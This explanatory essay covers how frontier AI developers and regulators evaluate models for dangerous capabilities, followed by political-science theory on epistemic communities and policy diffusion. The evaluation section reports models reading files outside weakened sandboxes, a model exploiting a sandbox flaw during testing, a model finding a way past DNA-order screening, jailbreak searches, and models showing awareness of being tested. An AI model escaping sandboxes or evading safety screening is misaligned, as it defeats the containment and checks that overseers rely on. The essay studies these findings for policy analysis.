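# Expert communities and the spread of AI evaluation methods among developers and regulators

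## Evaluation methods and the organisations that use them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The evaluations most relevant to policy test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can tell from such a model's design what it will be able to do, so developers test it during training and again before release. Outside organisations and government institutes also run their own tests, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have given developers legal duties that evaluations help them meet.

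AI evaluations cover a wide range of risks. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, includes child safety, bias and privacy among the things to test for, along with emerging risks such as AI-assisted bioweapon production. Results in biology and cybersecurity affect release decisions most, since they may lead a developer to withhold a capability from the general public.

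### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that results for different models are comparable. The simplest benchmarks are question-and-answer tests of a model's knowledge, which SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, calls static evaluations. SecureBio built one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), with the Center for AI Safety. It uses multiple-choice questions with images, and expert virologists average 0.221 on it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model (a system card is the document in which a developer publishes test results alongside a new model). Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they become less useful over time because their questions and answers end up in the data on which developers train later models.

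In red teaming, people probe a model freely and adapt to its answers, looking for dangerous help or for gaps in its safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, which suggests that results can depend heavily on who does the rating. Software can do part of the work of testing safeguards. OpenAI reported that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics chip to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that defeat a model's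 safeguards across many different requests.

A human uplift study compares people who work with a model to people who work without it, and the difference between the two groups is the uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised controlled trial in which novices attempted hands-on laboratory work. Benchmarks cannot replace such a trial because they don't measure whether a beginner can get expert-level help from a model or apply it through a long and messy task. The few earlier studies of laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, used independent adjudicators, and describe the trial as the largest public one on its question. The trial was slow by industry standards, and its models were more than half a year old when the paper appeared in February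 2026.

An agent task gives a model tools and a goal and lets it work through many steps. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied one to Anthropic. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It must predict the numbers for further sequences and design new sequences that would score highly. It has two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people since 2018, with a limit of two to three hours, so the model's score can be compared with theirs.

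Agent tasks can also show what a model tends to do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that had been deliberately weakened. Most of the scenarios could not be solved within the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

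Unlike these, a dangerous-capability evaluation is defined by its subject and can take any format. It tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm, or cause such harm itself. For example, companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and a SecureBio evaluation tests whether a model can design fragments that would pass the screening and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of the ten pathogens in the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a "railfree" variant of an OpenAI model did better on a DNA-screening evaluation than any model SecureBio had tested before. The variant also found a way past certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor in practice.

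### From a test to a decision

An evaluation score has consequences only if someone has decided beforehand how it will be used. Large developers do this in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links evaluation results to safeguards the developer promises to apply. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Mythos 5.1 system card of September 2026 shows how the company applied it.

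The policy names two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons.

For CB-1, Anthropic chose three automated evaluations: a pair of long virology tasks, the VCT, and the DNA-screening test. It then tried to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model with its safeguards in place refuses many questions about pathogens, so a low score could reflect refusal rather than ignorance. Several of the scores therefore come from an earlier "helpful-only" version without those safeguards, and participants in the human-run tests generally used that version with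 web search and research tools. The helpful-only version still sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic concedes that elicitation is error-prone even for experienced researchers.

Anthropic set each score against a level that it had defined as notable:

| Evaluation | Mythos 5.1 | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
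| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221 (experts' average) |
| DNA screening evasion | 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10, by at least one method |

Anthropic concluded from these results and its other evidence only that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, but it treated the threshold as met. The margin of one hundredth on the first task mattered little, because the company had handled earlier models the same way. Because of this designation, Anthropic uses classifiers to check exchanges in real time, controls who may have exemptions, pays people who report weaknesses, and secures the model against theft. It also released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

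Anthropic reached the opposite decision on CB-2, judging with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold despite high automated scores. The model beat the 90th-percentile human at prediction on the RNA task and passed the notable level on a second Dyno test, which concerns whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. The evidence against CB-2 came from people who had worked with the model. They reported that it rarely produced new ideas, returned to the same design however they prompted it, and made order-of-magnitude errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Anthropic still kept the wider biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

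The scores therefore informed the judgement but did not determine it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), complains that such decisions come down to "vibes" and asks what number would have triggered CB-2. He agrees with Anthropic's answer on biology for the later model and thinks the process usually ends in good decisions. He objects to the handling of the threshold for automated AI research, for which one of Anthropic's criteria has been a sustained doubling, because of AI, in the pace of its AI progress. METR, which tests models for autonomous abilities, had just estimated a speed-up inside the company of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. That estimate concerned a different internal model, but it is close enough to the threshold for his objection to have force. The thresholds can also change, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk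 Report* (2026) include updated ones for both automated AI research and novel weapons.

OpenAI similarly links tests to capability thresholds under its Preparedness Framework. According to *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model reached this level and that the company strengthened its protections accordingly. By November 2026, the thresholds also appeared in the layout of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has separate headings for evaluations relevant to "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities.

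### Who needs what from an evaluation

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use evaluations for two purposes that Weidinger and colleagues distinguish. The people training a model use development evaluations to check how the current version is doing, and these need to be quick and repeatable. Developers use assurance evaluations to help decide whether to release a model. These need to be closer to an outside check, with prompts that the training team has never seen, because a team that can see a test will eventually improve the score without improving the model.

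Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its tests. Examples are METR, SecureBio and Frontier Design Group, which ran an exercise for Anthropic that paired biologists with specialists in language models. These evaluators first need access to the model before release, and preferably to a version without safeguards, so the developer controls much of what they can find out. Most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 took place inside Anthropic. Giving outsiders access also carries risks. While one of Anthropic's outside partners was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in the sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. Before the release of Astra, OpenAI said that it would give outside testers recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations.

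AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and Frontier Design. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may be able to run some tests that touch on national security. An institute needs evaluations that inform ministers and that institutes in other countries can recognise. It must also compete with far richer companies for staff, and it needs deeper access to models than a company's public interface may offer.

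To make a test a legal requirement, legislators and regulators need terms precise enough to write into a rule and evidence that an official can check without having built the model. The EU's AI Office, unlike most safety institutes, can demand information from developers and impose penalties. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for regulatory regimes, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

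The organisations that use evaluations have conflicting needs. Keeping an assurance test secret protects it from contamination, but a regulator or rival who wants to check the result needs to see the test. Rules work best when their terms stay the same for years, but a benchmark may be out of date in months.

### A young field with similar tests

Although these groups have different needs, similar tests now appear in company policies, the work of government institutes and legislation, as does the practice of tying results to thresholds. The field had little time to settle on these methods, and few people have long experience of this work. In 2024 the OECD essay still described evaluation as nascent, with no standard approach to quality or consistency.

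Political science offers two explanations for why the tests resemble each other. One is that an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and shared beliefs about cause and effect, shapes what decision-makers want. On this account, the tests are similar because the same people, or people who think alike, advised on them.

In policy diffusion, one organisation's adoption of a practice changes the chance that another will adopt it. The second organisation may have seen evidence that the practice works, or it may be following a respected peer, reacting to a rival or obeying a law.

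Whether a method spread, why it spread, and whether it measures what its users think it measures are separate questions. In Anthropic's card, Dyno's test of virus shells is called AAV capsid packaging prediction. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) used the same name as a heading. The shared name is weak evidence of spread, since two tests may have the same name but different content. It also does not establish the cause. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, both may have bought from one supplier, or specialists may have recommended the task to each company separately.

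Weidinger and colleagues distinguish internal validity, whether a measurement is accurate, from external validity, whether the result holds outside the test. The DNA-screening evaluation has a problem with internal validity. Anthropic plans to drop it because the automatic grading can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not, although SecureBio has used a test of the same kind on an OpenAI model. Doubts about external validity affect more evaluations. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often included suspicions of being tested than those of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic accepts this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing, and research into the model's internal workings.

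## How expert communities influence policy

In *Introduction*, which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) asks why governments with different interests sometimes settle on the same policy for a technical problem. Haas argues that when a problem is new and complicated, ministers may not know where their country's interest lies, and they learn it partly from the specialists they consult. He therefore questions the many theories of international relations that assume a government knows what it wants and focus on whether it has the power to get it.

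### Who belongs to an epistemic community

Besides recognised expertise, the members of an epistemic community have, in Haas's definition, an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. They may come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They have four features in common:

- principled beliefs, the values that give members a reason to act
- causal beliefs, which concern what leads to what, and from which members infer which policy will produce which result
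- notions of validity, the criteria by which members decide what counts as knowledge in their field
- a policy enterprise, a set of practices that members direct at a set of problems, presumably because they expect people to be better off as a result

Policy can depend heavily on scientists' causal beliefs, as the cholera example in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) shows. Scientists long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. Governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines only after scientists reached a consensus in the late 1890s.

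An epistemic community's notions of validity are internal to the group. Ernst Haas, Peter Haas's father, had earlier described communities that also accept tests of reality from outside. Peter Haas is more sceptical of universal standards and relies on the group's own tests. He adds that outsiders may agree that such tests exist without being able to identify or evaluate them. A government that relies on an epistemic community therefore has limited means of checking the community's advice.

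Two of the four features are enough to separate epistemic communities from the other groups that try to influence policy, as in this grid from Haas's article:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principled beliefs | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| No shared principled beliefs | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

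Economists as a whole are a profession. They share methods and a body of knowledge, but not a view of what governments should do. Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community, because they also work systematically towards particular policies. In the international management of whaling, cetologists (scientists who study whales) formed an epistemic community, whaling industry managers were an economic interest group, and environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. Government agencies differ from all these groups because they work largely to preserve their missions and budgets.

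A companion grid sorts the same groups by whether their members agree on a body of knowledge and whether they have common interests. Most groups stay in the same cell, but bureaucratic coalitions move into the cell with interest groups because their members share interests without agreeing on the facts.

### From uncertainty to routine

Haas's causal sequence begins with uncertainty, which can arise when governments depend on one another's choices to reach their goals, or when an action may have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Ministers then need an account of how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they interfered with it. Raw data and guesses about other governments' intentions are of little help.

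Policymakers do not always notice that they need help. Haas thinks it often takes a crisis or shock to break an institution's habits. Experts can cause the shock themselves, for instance when a scientific finding reaches the news and alarms both politicians and the public. After a shock, leaders cannot easily tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in power, and their standing procedures may stop working.

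The experts then explain the problem's causes, point out its links to other issues, and help a government, or a faction within it, work out what it stands to gain or lose. They also help write policies. Much of their influence comes from ruling options out. Haas draws here on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that organisations look for an acceptable option instead of examining every possible one. If experts persuade a ministry that certain options cannot work, ministers still make the decision, but they choose among the remaining options.

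Some leaders ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas accepts this, but he thinks experts recruited for political reasons may still move policy in directions the leaders did not intend.

An expert community's influence lasts when its members take posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, a process Haas calls institutionalisation. They gain power within national administrations and the secretariats of international organisations, and their view of the problem becomes a working assumption. Officials who have accepted this view may pass it on to other governments, while the experts exchange ideas across borders through conferences, journals and joint research. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) suggests that officials may eventually adopt an established community's ideas out of habit, especially in technical areas where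 the political stakes are low or hidden. The community then keeps its advisory role until another crisis casts doubt on its competence.

Haas expects experts to have more influence when governments regulate an issue for the first time. Decision-makers without strong views on a subject have little basis for disputing the experts' interpretation, and their decisions tend to set the pattern for later cases. In the 1970s, for example, Norway's oil ministry applied the same safety regulations to offshore oil rigs as it had earlier applied to oil tankers. This example supports the claim that early decisions shape later ones, but it does not show that experts have more influence over the first rules than over later ones.

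### Accepted belief and correct belief

Haas's theory is about political influence, and he states that it is not mainly about whether the advice is correct. An epistemic community supplies knowledge its members agree on, and he treats knowledge as accepted belief, which may or may not be correct. He is not a complete relativist, since he thinks competing groups can test their conclusions and more accurate accounts may win acceptance over time. In the meantime, a common understanding can have serious unforeseen consequences, as in his example of the "cult of the offensive" before the First World War, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera has studied.

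Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if they meet anomalies that undermine their causal beliefs, which should limit the damage from mistaken advice. An interest group would carry on, because its members want the policy for other reasons. In an earlier book, which Dunlop quotes, Haas describes withdrawal as retracting advice or suspending judgement. Dunlop takes him to mean that members withdraw when their causal beliefs face a serious challenge that they cannot settle among themselves. Ordinary disagreement is not enough, since Haas expects intense internal debates and thinks they can end in a new consensus.

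Researchers can apply this criterion by checking what members did when the evidence turned against them. However, a group that relies on its own tests of validity may fail to recognise an anomaly. Haas also writes that members' networks and institutional ties give them moral support for unpopular views, strengthen their commitment, and discourage them from recanting later. He does not say how strong the contrary evidence must be to overcome those ties.

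### The ozone case

Haas's own case study in the special issue, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), concerns the international agreement to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that manufacturers used in products such as spray cans and foam packaging. James Lovelock, an independent scientist, found CFCs in the stratosphere with equipment he had designed. He assumed they were inert and useful only as an indicator for his instruments. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. This new causal belief made CFCs a problem for governments, although the hypothesis received little publicity until an American Chemical Society conference that September.

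Politicians had no easy way to check the claim. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes occur in the stratosphere, and most computer models used about 150 of these or fewer. The models' projections of ozone levels a hundred years ahead were extremely sensitive to the rate of emissions. The projected effects on public health were 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

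In May 1985, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and two co-authors reported unexpectedly large losses of ozone over Antarctica. In November 1986, the US State Department set out principles for an international protocol. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) held a scientific meeting in 1987 to compare what different models predicted under various strategies for controlling CFCs. Such a comparison narrows the options by letting scientists tell negotiators which controls would be too weak. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and in June 1990, 93 countries agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals.

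The sequence fits the theory, but it does not prove that the experts brought about the treaty. To show that they did, Haas wants researchers to identify a community's members, establish their beliefs, trace their activities, work out which credible outcomes their influence ruled out, and consider other explanations. He calls this work straightforward but painstaking.

A researcher can look for a community's members among the names that recur on delegate lists and the people who drafted background reports. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart that follows Haas's account, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, along with scientists at Harvard, NASA and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Chemistry. It also includes two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Their presence illustrates how a community gains a place in government, but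 makes the experts' influence harder to separate from American policy.

Early publications, speeches, interviews and testimony to legislatures provide evidence of members' beliefs. Where a field uses mathematical models, Haas suggests checking whether people use the same key variables and equations, a method well suited to atmospheric chemistry. Values are harder to document, and Dunlop notes that experts' normative beliefs can be sensitive.

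Haas based his account of the members' activities on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and on UNEP and State Department files. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the members gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. Their strategies ranged from persuading individuals to capturing decision-making channels. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the circumstances in which other governments and firms had to decide. Haas concludes that the community affected the timing and strictness of regulation, which implies that without it the controls would have been later or weaker.

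A rival explanation gives more weight to the companies. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that corporations became central because ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution more than many other environmental problems did. The disagreement matters most for DuPont. The company's change of position strongly supports Haas if scientists convinced it, but the experts explain much less if it mainly expected to profit from substitutes. Haas points out that corporate atmospheric scientists kept to their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs, but this is not evidence about the executives who set the company's policy.

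Congress was another source of pressure. When Senator John Chafee asked at a hearing in May 1987 whether his bills had helped in negotiations for a strong treaty, Benedick said they had. The experts probably affected the result, but their contribution is hard to separate from those of Congress and DuPont. Haas recommends two comparisons that would help with such problems: between countries where a community was active and countries where it was not, and between the periods before, during and after its activity.

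The agreement also came before some of the strongest evidence. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book, examines major changes in scientific understanding that followed the Montreal Protocol. In October 1987, a month after the negotiations ended, the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases containing chlorine were largely responsible for the changes over Antarctica. Later research supported the experts, but Haas's theory would explain the treaty equally well without that support.

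### When experts persuade

Researchers have since looked for the conditions that make experts persuasive. Cross condensed a review of their findings by the political scientist Anthony Zito, and her main points are as follows:

| Condition | Experts are more likely to persuade when |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | the issue is new, complex or politically prominent, or decision-makers are unhappy with past policy |
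| Access | they can reach all the necessary top decision-makers and anticipate what others will want |
| Timing | they try to shape the terms of the first debate, or deal with a technical phase of decision-making |
| Coalitions | competing networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims, and the experts share professional norms and status |
| Subject | respected numerical data exist, the issue concerns natural systems, and the experts' goals fit existing institutional norms |

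These findings come from different scholars and cases, so the table does not establish which conditions matter most. Several come from research on advocacy coalitions, which are alliances that also use knowledge to influence policy. The ozone scientists met many of the conditions. They worked on a new and complex problem in a natural system, used numerical models, and had members inside the State Department. Their success is therefore weak evidence about experts in less favourable positions. Dunlop similarly regards Haas's cases as examples of the most influence experts can have.

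Zito deliberately chose a favourable case for his study of acid rain policy in the European Union. The EU gives experts many points of access, but it also gives others many chances to block a proposal. He concluded that experts are more likely to influence policy early on, while the costs of change are unknown, existing policies are unclear and a crisis has created new uncertainty. This agrees with Haas's claim about first regulation.

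Cross gives uncertainty a smaller role than Haas does. She regards it as a nearly constant feature of international politics and doubts that more uncertainty necessarily gives experts more influence. She thinks the internal workings of the community matter more. She proposes that a cohesive community is more persuasive and that cohesion depends on professionalism, which she divides into selection and training, the frequency and quality of meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture. A community need not be strong in all of them.

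Cross's examples come mainly from the European Union. Member states' ambassadors receive instructions from their capitals and have good reasons to bargain hard, but Cross finds that they tend instead to persuade their capitals of the benefits of common action. When their instructions conflict with an existing consensus, senior military officials often stay away from the meeting and send deputies to read the instructions out. Generals and admirals on the EU's Military Committee told Cross in 2009 that they had no trouble reaching consensus. They also played a large part in a 2005 plan for Europe's future defence needs, which member states accepted.

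These cases make cohesion a plausible cause of influence, but interviews with a community's members are weak evidence of the community's effect on others, and Cross herself calls for more comparative research. Cross writes that strong social ties can help a community overcome disagreements about substance and so persuade outsiders. But the same ties could lead members to set aside a doubt that, by Haas's criterion, should have made them withdraw.

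### Objections to the theory

David Toke and Ronald Krebs, whose criticisms Cross summarises, think that scholars overstate how easily experts reach decision-makers. Other groups also compete for their attention, and Toke argues that governments may know more than experts about handling a crisis. Krebs accepts that experts might dominate technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution, but doubts that leaders rely on them on basic issues of international politics. Cross replies that many experts work inside government, where they have direct access to decision-makers.

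The ozone case supports her reply, but access of this kind can reduce experts' independence. Dunlop distinguishes communities that form on their own from those that decision-makers assemble, sometimes to justify a decision they have already made. For example, European leaders already wanted economic and monetary union when they appointed the Delors Committee of monetary experts to work out how to achieve it. Dunlop also suggests that researchers use a more modest standard of success and look first at what decision-makers learned from the experts, because the effect on final policy is usually indirect.

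Krebs also asks whether experts are simply pursuing their own careers or reflecting their countries' cultures and strategic interests. Haas answers that shared values and causal beliefs offset the pressure to please politicians or advance a career. He mentions C. Everett Koop, a US Surgeon General who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Individual examples cannot settle the question. Dunlop cites Mitchell and colleagues, who surveyed nuclear scientists in the United States and the EU and concluded that left-right values and national context both affected the scientists' policy preferences. Krebs therefore seems partly right, even if the scientists gave their advice in good faith.

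Cross thinks researchers can investigate motives through interviews, founding documents and public statements. A group whose goals come from something other than its expertise would fall outside her definition. That protects the concept from the objection, but it means researchers cannot call a group an epistemic community until they have examined its motives.

James Sebenius, who wrote in the same special issue as Haas, argued that experts often succeed by bargaining. They start with a "natural coalition" of people who already agree with them and make deals until they have a "winning coalition". Cross attributes European ambassadors' agreements to a common culture and persuasion, which partly answers Sebenius. But the ozone experts persuaded people and also captured decision-making channels, and Benedick thought pressure from Congress had helped. Dunlop accepts that experts have to be politically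 active and may need allies with more political skill. The two accounts are compatible if experts' causal beliefs determine what they bargain for.

Dunlop first criticized Haas in 2000 for not saying which of the four features best explains what a community wants. This matters for groups with only some of the features, which may include AI evaluators. Cross responds by making professionalism central, but this adds another property without ranking the original four. In her later chapter, Dunlop reads Haas as treating causal beliefs and notions of validity as essential, because a community without them could not give authoritative advice. Her reading fits the withdrawal criterion, which depends on both.

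Few researchers check for the four features. Dunlop found 638 works across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's introduction, but few that identify a community by its beliefs. More often, scholars use "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who give policy advice.

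## How practices spread between organisations

An epistemic community can make governments' policies alike by giving them all the same advice, even if no government looks at what the others do. Fabrizio Gilardi's review *Transnational diffusion* reports a consensus that policy diffusion results from interdependence, where one actor's choice affects another's. Two governments that arrive at the same policy separately are therefore not an example of diffusion.

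*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews four explanations for the spread of policies between countries: learning, competition, coercion and social construction, which other researchers usually call emulation. According to the social construction explanation, countries get their idea of good policy partly from epistemic communities, so research on policy diffusion overlaps with research on those communities.

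In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) looked for the same four mechanisms in the spread of anti-smoking laws among American cities. When they write that cities learn or compete, they mean the mayors, council members and officials who make the decisions.

### Learning

An organisation learns when evidence from others' experience changes its belief about whether a practice works. A council considering a smoking ban in restaurants could find out whether fewer people smoke in cities with a ban, whether restaurants there lost customers, and whether voters punished the politicians responsible. It adopts the ban if the results were good and it expects similar ones.

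If organisations learn from each other's results, there should be a gap between the first adoptions and later ones, because results take months or years to appear. This learning should also continue for a long time, because evidence about a practice stays relevant. Practices that worked should spread further than those that failed, and adopters should be able to name the results that persuaded them.

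Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in response to evidence, shows what learning requires. A regulator that doesn't know how often an inspection method succeeds can describe its belief with a Beta distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every success rate between 0 and 1. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so a regulator with a Beta(2, 2) belief starts with a mean of 0.50. It considers rates near 0.50 more likely than rates near 0 or 1.

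The regulator then sees how the method turned out in eight organisations. It succeeded in six and failed in two. The rule is to add the successes to a and the failures to b:

Beta(2 + 6, 2 + 2) = Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 8/12 ≈ 0.67

The new mean lies between the old one and the observed success rate of 0.75. The regulator is also more certain, since the standard deviation of its belief falls from about 0.22 to 0.13. If it adopts only methods that it expects to succeed at least 60% of the time, the evidence changes its decision. A regulator with a firmer starting belief of Beta(20,20) would move only to a mean of 26/48, or 0.54, and would not adopt the method.

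If the regulator sees eight organisations adopt the method but learns nothing about the outcomes, it has no successes or failures to add, so its belief stays at Beta(2,2). The adoptions would be indirect evidence if each organisation had acted on its own results, but not in an information cascade, where each organisation copies earlier choices and ignores its own evidence. Selective publication can also mislead the regulator. If the two organisations where the method failed don't publish their results, the regulator sees six successes out of six, and its mean estimate rises to 8/10, or 0.80.

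Real decisions are harder than this example, which assumes that the eight results are independent and that the method would work as well for the regulator as it did elsewhere. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, concluding a volume of studies on diffusion, think that learning in the way economics textbooks describe requires more information and inference than governments can manage. They found much stronger support for competition and emulation than for learning of this kind. Governments may still learn in a cruder way, by choosing an option that seems to have succeeded somewhere else.

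### What learning can change

The regulator in the example can update its belief because it knows what counts as success. Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, examines what happens when people also disagree about what counts as success. He defines social learning as policymakers deliberately changing a policy's aims or methods in response to past experience or new information. This definition is broader than the one in the diffusion literature because it includes learning from a government's own experience.

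Hall separates the goals of a policy from its instruments and their settings. A government that wants to relieve the financial problems of the elderly may choose a pension as its instrument and then set the level of payment. He distinguishes three levels of change, with examples from British economic policy between 1970 and 1989:

- In first-order change, only the settings change. Most adjustments in the annual budget were of this kind.
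- In second-order change, the instruments change as well, but the goals stay largely the same. Britain introduced "cash limits" to control public spending in 1976.
- In third-order change, the ranking of goals also changes, as when Britain moved from Keynesian to monetarist economic policy.

Policymakers normally work within what Hall calls a policy paradigm, a framework of ideas that defines the problem, goals and suitable instruments. Supporters of rival paradigms often cannot agree on which data would settle their dispute. Hall therefore expects third-order change, in which one paradigm replaces another, to be "more sociological than scientific". Policy failures can weaken an old paradigm, but the outcome also depends on who holds influential positions and which experts politicians treat as authoritative.

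The two sides would disagree about which of the eight cases in the Beta example were successes, and more cases would not settle this.

Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, doubts that Hall's three levels involve different processes. He found similar distributions of budget changes at three levels of aggregation, which suggests that a single process may produce them all. Hall's categories are still useful for describing what has spread, because an organisation can borrow an instrument from another without sharing its goals.

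### Emulation

Emulation means adopting a practice because of who else has it, without evidence of its results. Shipan and Volden call this imitation and compare it to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Learning, by contrast, depends on observing consequences, as when a child avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it.

Cities may emulate others to improve their reputation. Leaders of a small city may hope that adopting the policies of a larger, wealthier city will make people regard theirs as favourably. They have no reason to wait for results, so emulation should happen soon after the admired city acts, then fade as they find other ways to resemble it. Other likely signs of emulation are that adopters cite the admired organisation but not its results, and that they copy details that do not suit their own circumstances.

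Emulation can still produce good policy if the leading city chose well. But a policy that suits a large city may not suit a small one, and nobody has checked whether it does.

### Competition

In competition, an actor responds to what its rivals do and to what it stands to gain or lose as a result. A council may believe that a smoking ban would improve health and still reject it because diners could drive to the next town. Once the next town has a ban, that objection no longer applies. Competition can therefore delay a policy that every city would accept if the others had it too.

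Competition can speed adoption. If cities gain from having compatible infrastructure, each has more reason to follow a standard once its neighbours have done so. In other areas, competition may be harmful. For example, American states that fear attracting welfare claimants may have an incentive to keep benefits low.

Garrett and colleagues found that competition matters where investors can directly connect a government's policy to their own returns, as with taxation and investor protection. Competitive pressure should come specifically from rivals, whether or not anyone admires them, and last as long as a rival's policy does. In the smoking case it should also be local, since few diners will travel far to a restaurant that allows smoking.

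### Coercion

An actor adopts a practice under coercion when a law, a funder or a more powerful actor requires it. A powerful state or an international financial institution may pressure a country by threatening sanctions or offering conditional aid. In the United States, the threat of losing federal highway funds led states to lower speed limits and raise the drinking age.

When coercion spreads a practice, adoptions should cluster around the date the requirement takes effect and stop at the limits of its jurisdiction. Adopters are also likely to use the rule's wording. Their behaviour is poor evidence of their beliefs, since an organisation may comply with a requirement it considers useless.

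Coercion can also prevent adoption. Some American states passed laws that prohibited or limited local smoking restrictions, a practice called pre-emption. When North Carolina did so, it gave local governments three months to pass rules that would remain valid. They passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before. Someone who didn't know about the state law could mistake a sudden rise like this for rapid learning or emulation.

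### Pressures towards similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell ask why organisations in the same field become so alike, a process they call isomorphism. They argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as its main sources, and they describe three kinds of pressure: coercive, mimetic and normative.

Coercive pressure corresponds closely to coercion in the diffusion literature. Mimetic pressure corresponds to emulation and adds a reason for it. *Institutional Isomorphism*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the article, explains that organisations may become similar because they need to reduce uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know which method works can at least choose one that others regard as normal.

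Normative pressure comes from the standards of a profession and has no exact counterpart among the four mechanisms. Two organisations may adopt the same practice because both employ people with the same training, even if neither has looked at what the other does. This resembles the influence of an epistemic community, although members of a profession need not share a policy aim.

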